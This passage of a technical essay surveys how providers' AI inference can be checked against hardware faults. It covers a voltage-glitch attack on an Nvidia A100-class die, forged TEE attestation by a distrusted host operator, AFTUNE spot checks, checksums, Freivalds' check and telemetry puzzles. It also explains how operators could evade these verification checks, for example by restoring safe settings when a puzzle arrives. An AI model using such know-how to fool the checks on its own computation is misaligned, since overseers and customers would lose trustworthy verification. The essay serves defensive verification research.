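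In November 2026, an engineer who publishes as Kate reported the third case, a voltage attack on the GA100, the die (piece of silicon) inside Nvidia's A100 data-center GPU. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes the attack on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that contains the same die with many of its parts switched off. The attack let the card's owner blow fuses of their choice and so alter settings Nvidia had fixed at the factory.

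The card normally offers 8 gigabytes of memory. Nine of the ten cards that Kate examined could use 80 gigabytes after the change, and the tenth could use 64. The cards also ended up with more working compute units than a normal A100 and ran about 18% faster in one test. Ernicke adds in the German news report *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the changes are permanent and require soldering. Kate told Nvidia about the problem before publishing.

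Nvidia also uses fuses for security features, and Leong writes in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (2026) that the attack temporarily bypassed secure boot. But neither Kate's summary nor the coverage by Leong and Ernicke shows any effect on attestation keys. Changing a setting does not show that an attacker can read a secret key, and Nvidia introduced confidential computing only with Hopper, the generation after the GA100. The result is therefore not evidence that anyone can forge an attestation report from a current Nvidia GPU.

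This attack does show that a voltage fault can work on a data-center die, at least in the circuit that controls the fuses. The "fault injection countermeasures" in Nvidia's Ampere generation may protect other circuits, but they did not stop this attack on an Ampere chip.

A more ordinary concern is that the unlocked cards might miscalculate. Manufacturers often switch off parts of a chip that failed factory tests, but they also switch off parts to create cheaper products. Ernicke notes that Kate's results don't show which reason applied to a given card. Kate enabled only the units that appeared to work and tried the cards with widely used inference software. Even so, a compute unit that narrowly failed Nvidia's tests might seem fine during a few days of normal use and still miscalculate occasionally.

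### When the host operator runs the building

Defenders of trusted hardware can reply that the forgeries all began with physical access to a machine. Data centers restrict entry, vet their technicians and isolate their server management networks. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat these measures as one layer of a secure system and say attestation adds others. This is a good reply for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants, since neither can easily attach a device to a server's memory.

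Pointing to the data centre's physical security is a much weaker reply when the customer distrusts the host operator, who employs the guards and technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. Their device can be installed in one brief visit, and the attack then runs entirely in software. A dishonest technician could install it, someone could tamper with the server during delivery, or a government could compel the operator to allow the installation.

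The AMD attack weakens the reply further. Buhren and Krachenfels explain that someone with extracted keys can fake reports without physical access to the target machine. An attacker could take the keys from a processor bought for the purpose and never enter the data center. Both AMD's and Nvidia's reports identify the individual chip, so a verifier could guard against this by accepting reports only from chips known to be in a particular building. That would not help if the building's owner had extracted the keys from its own chips.

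The defenders' reply is therefore stronger when the company serving the model does not control the hardware. If a startup rents servers from a large cloud company, the customer may distrust the startup but have no reason to think that the cloud company would help it cheat. The startup's staff cannot reach the hardware, so the building's security protects the customer. If a laboratory serves its own model from its own data center, the same measures protect the laboratory from outsiders but do little for a customer who distrusts the laboratory. That customer would need an outside check on the building, such as independent inspectors.

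Attacks that need a hardware device are harder for a dishonest operator to carry out at scale. To forge reports across a fleet with DDRop, an operator would presumably have to fit a device to every server involved, and many employees would have to know or fail to notice. This makes it risky to swap models across the whole fleet. Deceiving one important customer is much easier, because a few servers might be enough.

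Good locks and honest staff also don't prevent errors when the host operator undervolts its GPUs to save electricity, since nobody breaks in and the technicians may be following company policy.

### Putting the check inside the TEE

A TEE can also check a calculation that took place outside it. AFTUNE, the auditing system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, uses a TEE on the provider's servers to recompute parts of the model's computation. A customer can then have a closed model's reply checked without receiving the weights.

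The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, then runs the model on ordinary GPUs. It divides the model's layers into blocks and records the values that pass from each block to the next. It sends the customer hashes of those values so that it cannot change the values later. The customer picks blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A program inside the TEE loads a chosen block, recomputes its output from the recorded input and checks whether the result matches the recorded output within a tolerance, and the customer receives only the verdict.

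AFTUNE uses a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) because CPU TEEs are widely available and support on other chips is less consistent. CPU TEEs are far too slow to run everything; training even a small image model entirely inside one took about 31 times as long as normal. AFTUNE avoids most of this slowdown by recording the training and checking small blocks of it in the TEE afterward. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, recording added between 11% and 28% to the fine-tuning time, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

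AFTUNE combines attestation with recomputation, which is a sensible approach to hardware faults. Attestation shows the customer which checking program ran, and recomputation tests the GPU's results. A GPU that miscalculates does not affect the CPU that repeats the work, so the TEE can detect an error that a GPU attestation report would not reveal.

A spot check detects the error only if the customer picks the corrupted block. In one example from the paper, a dishonest provider corrupts 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a customer who checks ten at random has about a 65% chance of catching it. A brief fault corrupts only one block, so the same ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. A single inference has far fewer blocks, so checking all of them is more realistic. For example, if a model's 40 layers are grouped into blocks of four, the customer would need ten checks per request.

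The number format limits the method more severely. In bfloat16, honest inference runs differed so much that the team considered the required tolerance too wide for a meaningful guarantee. Switching to 32-bit numbers reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Many providers serve their models in bfloat16, so small arithmetic faults could go undetected even in a block that the customer checked.

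AFTUNE also inherits the weaknesses of the TEE. The paper does not cover attacks on TEEs, but it assumes that the cloud provider is dishonest or compromised and controls everything outside the TEE. Such a provider normally also has physical access to the server. If it could forge the attestation report, it could replace the checking program with one that approves every block, and the customer would see no sign of the change.

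A customer who did not trust the provider's TEE could ask an outside auditor to repeat the check on separate hardware. But the auditor would need the weights of the chosen blocks, and AFTUNE is designed to keep the weights with the provider.

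## What detecting induced faults would require

Recomputation and sampled proofs miss faults in unchecked work, and attestation reports omit the chip's operating conditions. Some defenses act closer to the hardware. Those that intervene earliest would prevent faults by keeping the chip out of unsafe conditions.

### Limits on voltage and frequency

A GPU can miscalculate even when its voltage and frequency are each within the permitted range, so separate limits on the two values are not enough. The *Lightning* preprint proposes a table that lists which frequencies are safe at each voltage. The GPU would enforce this table whenever the operating system requested a change to either value.

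*Lightning* argues that the limit has to be in the GPU's own circuits, because a hostile hypervisor could undo a limit in the driver. Changing the circuits is expensive, and someone would still have to show that the listed voltage-frequency pairs are safe in all working conditions. That could be hard because the safe range shrinks as a chip heats up and ages. A table that stays valid for the life of the chip needs generous margins, so operators would have to give up much of the energy they could save by undervolting.

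*Lightning* also proposes a cheaper defense that changes only software. A TEE belonging to the tenant would verify the identity of both tenants and the hypervisor before they could send commands to the GPU's driver. But voltage attacks have also broken TEEs, so *Lightning* suggests keeping a secret identifier where only the computer's management engine, a small processor separate from the main CPU, can read it. The GPU would obey a command only if the identifier showed that the tenant had sent it. This defense would depend on the security of the management engine, and PMFault has already shown that attackers can change a CPU's voltage through a server's management hardware.

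Nvidia's confidential mode already gives the tenant's protected virtual machine much of the control over the GPU. That helps a startup that distrusts its host operator, but the startup's customers must trust the startup not to change the voltage and frequency settings. A limit on those settings built into the chip would protect customers from both the operator and the startup. It would not stop someone from attaching a device to the power supply, as in VoltPillager, or help if the chip had become too slow for its approved settings.

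### Sensors for late signals

Sensors inside the chip could detect some of these remaining faults. Rinkinen and colleagues describe two designs. One is a delay monitor, often built from a ring oscillator, which is a loop of logic gates that a signal travels around repeatedly. The signal slows when the voltage drops, so its speed roughly indicates how fast signals travel through the rest of the chip. Rinkinen and colleagues consider such monitors unreliable, presumably because the loop is a separate circuit and may not slow by the same amount as the path that fails.

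The other design, known as Razor, tests the real paths. It adds a second flip-flop at the end of a slow path and gives it a slightly later clock. If the two flip-flops store different values, the signal arrived late and the main flip-flop has probably stored a wrong value. Razor can detect a fault in the lowest mantissa bit as easily as one in the exponent. It can miss a signal so late that both flip-flops store the old value, and it covers only the paths the designers chose to protect. It also makes a chip considerably harder to design, and nobody can add it to an existing chip.

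For a verifier, the harder problem is getting a reading it can trust. If the GPU stops or repeats a calculation as soon as it detects a late signal, nobody has to read a record of the error. But if it only adds one to a counter, whoever runs the machine may be able to tamper with the count. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log.

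A signed attestation report would be a better place for the reading. Intel already includes the state of a voltage control in SGX attestation, but that state is only a setting. A single voltage measurement would not be much better, because the voltage could drop a moment later. A more useful report would include a count of the late signals detected by the sensors, from a counter that no software can reset, so that the verifier could check whether any had been detected since the previous report. The verifier would still depend on the signing key staying secret.

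### Checksums on matrix products

Software can look for wrong numbers left by faults that get past the sensors. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the row and column sums of a product can be worked out from sums over the original matrices. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, checks the product against these sums.

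Suppose a GPU multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], whose columns add up to 62 and 72. Software can predict those sums without using C. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72). If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80, which doesn't match the predicted 72, so the software detects the fault.

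*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a weighted sum can also locate the error. The second row should add up to 93, but the fault makes it 101, a difference of 8. If the software first multiplies each entry by its column number, the difference becomes 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

The repair works only if a row contains a single error. The stuck gates that Tung and colleagues simulated often corrupted several results at once, so real faults may not meet this condition. Errors can also cancel. If the 22 dropped to 14 while the 50 rose to 58, the second column would still add up to 72, though the row sums would reveal both errors.

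The column check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The running time can increase by much more, because the GPU may have to read the matrices from memory again. Huang and colleagues point out that memory access already limits the speed of language-model inference, and that adding checksums to every GPU program would take a lot of manual work. They protected only layers whose output is no larger than their input.

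### Freivalds' random check

Fixed sums are weak against a dishonest machine, which could produce errors that cancel out. Freivalds' check (1977) uses random combinations instead. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C contains 58 instead of 50, the two sides differ by 8 times the second entry of r. When each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check misses this error half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof that the chance of a miss is at most one half for any wrong product. Ten independent rounds therefore miss an error with probability at most 1 in 1,024. With exact arithmetic modulo a prime p, each entry of r can take p values, and the chance of a miss falls to at most 1/p per round, as *Maverick* (2026) states.

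The verifier must keep r secret and draw it only after the GPU has committed to its answer. For this reason, the protected verifier in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) freezes the GPU's claimed product before drawing r. An accidental fault cannot adapt to the check, and someone who disturbs a chip's voltage has little control over the exact errors, so ordinary column sums may be enough against hardware faults alone. Random vectors matter more when the software is also untrusted.

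The verifier also needs the weights. Lim and Yong note that a commitment to secret weights does not let an auditor multiply them by r. A TEE with access to the data can run the check instead. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* describes a TEE that checks a GPU's attention results in this way. Attention produces floating-point values, so the system uses normally distributed random numbers and a tolerance measured on honest runs.

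When the GPU multiplies a matrix by a single vector, checking the result takes as much work as repeating the calculation. A model that generates one reply at a time does such multiplications for every token. The check becomes worthwhile when the server processes a long prompt or many customers' requests together. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports tests in which ten rounds of the check, run one after another, added 3% to 12% to very large 32-bit multiplications and at least 200% to small ones. Running the rounds together made the check six to seven times faster on an H100.

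### Checksums on hardware that really fails

Rinkinen and colleagues tested checksums on real voltage faults. They calculated the sums of the VGG-16 classifier's weights in advance, then ran the classifier on their undervolted AMD card. For each linear layer, the GPU returned a checksum with its results. Checksums don't work for the nonlinear layers, so the GPU calculated those twice, using two different programs so that one fault was less likely to affect both in the same way. The server's CPU did the comparisons, and if it found a mismatch, it rejected the prediction, adjusted the GPU's operating point and repeated the inference.

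In tests on single operations, the checks caught close to 100% of the errors. They increased the energy used per inference by 1% to 3.9%, far less than undervolting saved. At the threshold the team chose, the checks reported more errors than had occurred, and a slightly tighter threshold would have caused constant alarms even at normal voltage.

This is the most relevant published test for induced faults, because the errors came from low voltage on a real GPU. However, the CPU that checked the results also controlled the GPU's voltage. That arrangement works for an operator who wants to save electricity safely, but a customer who distrusts the operator would need the comparison to run in attested software or on a machine the operator doesn't control.

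A test on faulty production hardware went much worse. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 15 servers known to be faulty and added checksums to all its linear layers. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one server. The researchers suspect that many errors were too small to exceed the detection threshold and that others occurred outside matrix multiplication. Computing the checksums also lowered the chips' utilization, which may have reduced the number of faults.

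Checksums may detect voltage faults better than these results suggest. In the undervolting experiments, errors appeared first in the multipliers, which checksums cover, whereas the faulty servers may have had defects anywhere.

### Thresholds for low-precision numbers

Ma and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic because the standard threshold does not work for bfloat16. The threshold comes from a rounding-error formula that holds only if Ku is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. For K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers and about 32 with bfloat16. When the team tried the threshold with bfloat16, it caused false alarms on healthy servers.

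In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 correct bfloat16 matrix multiplications on an Nvidia T4 GPU and set a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication had 4,096 rows, and a language model uses one row per token. A model with 32 blocks and seven such multiplications in each would therefore raise a false alarm about once in 4,500 prompts of 4,096 tokens. A provider could tolerate this rate if an alarm only triggered a rerun.

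Khosla then used software to flip single bits in finished products, 200 times for each group of bits.

| Flipped bit | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0% |

The check caught 76% of the errors in exponent bits overall, short of the 90% target that Khosla had set before collecting data. An early version of the analysis also counted some of the largest errors as passes, because they made the check's own result infinite or invalid and the comparison with the threshold then raised no alarm. Such a check has to handle infinite and invalid results separately.

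Gao and colleagues calculate a new threshold for each row from its average, largest and smallest values. Their method raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. It caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but at most a fifth of flips in the lowest exponent bit. On an Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI accelerator, it added an average of 12% to the time the multiplications took, while duplicating the work would have added more than 200%.

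Their finding about when to check may matter more for small faults. AI accelerators usually add up bfloat16 products at 32-bit precision and round only the final result. A check before that rounding can detect differences about 1,000 times smaller than a check afterward can. For example, an error of 0.14% in one of 256 similar numbers, like the errors on the undervolted AMD cards, changes their sum by about five parts in a million. A check before rounding might just detect that change, but a check afterward would miss it. Checking before rounding requires rewriting the program that does the multiplication.

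Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tried the thresholds from Gao and colleagues on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate speed tests, checksums slowed inference by roughly 6% to 13%. The paper compares checksums with a check that needs less computation and only limits how large each entry of a matrix product can be. In the worked example, the correct entry of 50 is the product of the row (3, 4), which has length 5, and the column (6, 8), which has length 10. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entry cannot exceed 5 × 10 = 50, so 58 fails the check. The check would miss a fault that reduced the 50 to 42.

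The limit is usually much looser than in this example. Even so, the limit check kept 99% of the checksums' ability to detect faults in these models and slowed inference by less than 5%. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksum thresholds may be just as loose, in which case both methods mainly catch very large errors. Both missed some bit flips that changed the model's text. The limit check kept only 55% of the checksums' ability on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the small component that decides which parts of the model process each token.

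All three studies simulated bit flips, and many of the flips hit the exponent. On the undervolted RTX 3090, nearly all the errors were in the mantissa. Checksums on bfloat16 results would therefore probably catch a smaller share of real voltage faults than these figures suggest.

Checksums also leave parts of the model uncovered, and the gap can be large. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites estimates that matrix multiplication takes between 43% and 97% of the running time in language-model workloads, so other operations can take more than half. Altenbernd and colleagues also had to exclude the multiplications inside FlashAttention, widely used software that merges the steps of attention into one program. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) proposes a single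 checksum for the whole attention step, including its nonlinear part.

Checksums can expose a damaged weight only if the software computed them before the damage occurred. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing the stored weights on the GPU. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and the proposal is meant to cut that to seconds so that operators can repeat the check often. The hash would reveal a single flipped bit in a weight, but not an arithmetic error during inference. Hardware attestation of the result depends on a planned extension of Intel's TDX to GPUs.

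### Separate machines and targeted audits

Repeating the work on another machine checks the whole model, including the parts that checksums leave out. Ma and colleagues paired each of their 15 faulty servers with a healthy one and compared the two after every attention and feed-forward step. During the forward pass, the part of training that resembles inference, nine of the 15 differed from their healthy partners. Up to 4% of the values in an attention step were wrong on the worst server, but only a few in a billion were wrong on another. This comparison was far more sensitive than the checksums, but it needed a second machine and enough communication to slow training greatly.

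Google has taken a less demanding approach with its Gemini models. According to Ma and colleagues, it uses additional hardware to scan for silent errors and isolates them by repeating calculations that should give identical results.

Most providers would rerun only a sample of their work, and a random sample is unlikely to include a rare fault, as with sampled proofs. Targeting the reruns therefore helps. Suppose one GPU in a fleet of 1,000 corrupts one reply in 100. Only one reply in 100,000 across the fleet is wrong, so an auditor sampling at random needs about 100,000 reruns on average to find one. If a sensor or checksum alarm identifies the bad GPU, the auditor needs an average of about 100 reruns of its replies.

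This kind of audit can find a bad machine, and the provider can then recheck everything that machine recently produced. However, the audit relies on records of which GPU produced each reply, and a dishonest provider could falsify those records.

### What governance telemetry adds

Some researchers want regulators to be able to monitor GPUs remotely, mainly to check whether the chips are doing the work their owners declared. Monfared and colleagues propose a way to do this without trusting the host or the GPU's own counters. An outside challenger sends the GPU a puzzle based on a fresh random number, then checks the answer and how long it took. A GPU that is secretly busy with other work should answer late. One type of puzzle has the GPU multiply large random matrices, and the challenger can check the product with random combinations of its rows and columns, much as in Freivalds' check.

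To detect induced faults, a verifier of faithful inference would also need to test the GPU's arithmetic without warning. A GPU with defective multipliers, or one that its operator undervolts to save electricity, might well return the wrong result for a multiplication. An unusually fast answer could also suggest that the chip is overclocked, but a low voltage would not affect the timing.

A host operator who deliberately causes faults could pass the test by restoring safe settings when a puzzle arrives. A correct answer also gives no evidence that the GPU correctly processed a customer's request a minute earlier. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of how heavily a GPU is used, and did not design them to find faults.

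The table compares how well each defense deals with different kinds of fault. A large error is one like a flipped high exponent bit.

| Defense | Large error | Rounding-sized error | One-off fault | Persistent fault | Test on GPUs with real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage and frequency limits in the chip | Prevents it if unsafe settings are the cause | Same | Same | No help against defects | None known |
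| Razor-type sensors | Yes, on protected paths | Yes, on protected paths | Yes | Only if signals arrive late | None known |
| Attested operating point | Shows risky conditions only | Same | Only if the record covers that moment | Only if conditions are unsafe | None known |
| Checksums (ABFT) | Mostly | Rarely, and only before rounding | Yes | Yes, if the weight sums predate the damage | Yes, on an undervolted AMD card |
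| Freivalds' check | Yes | Only with exact arithmetic | If it covers that product | Yes, with clean weights | None known |
| Hash of stored weights | In weights only | In weights only | No | In weights only | None known |
| Rerun on a separate machine | Yes | Only with exact matching | If someone reruns that request | Yes, with clean weights | On faulty production servers, during training |
| Targeted audits | Yes, in the sample | Only with exact matching | Rarely | Usually | None known |
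| Telemetry puzzles | Only during a puzzle | Only with exact arithmetic | No | Often, if it affects multiplication | None known |
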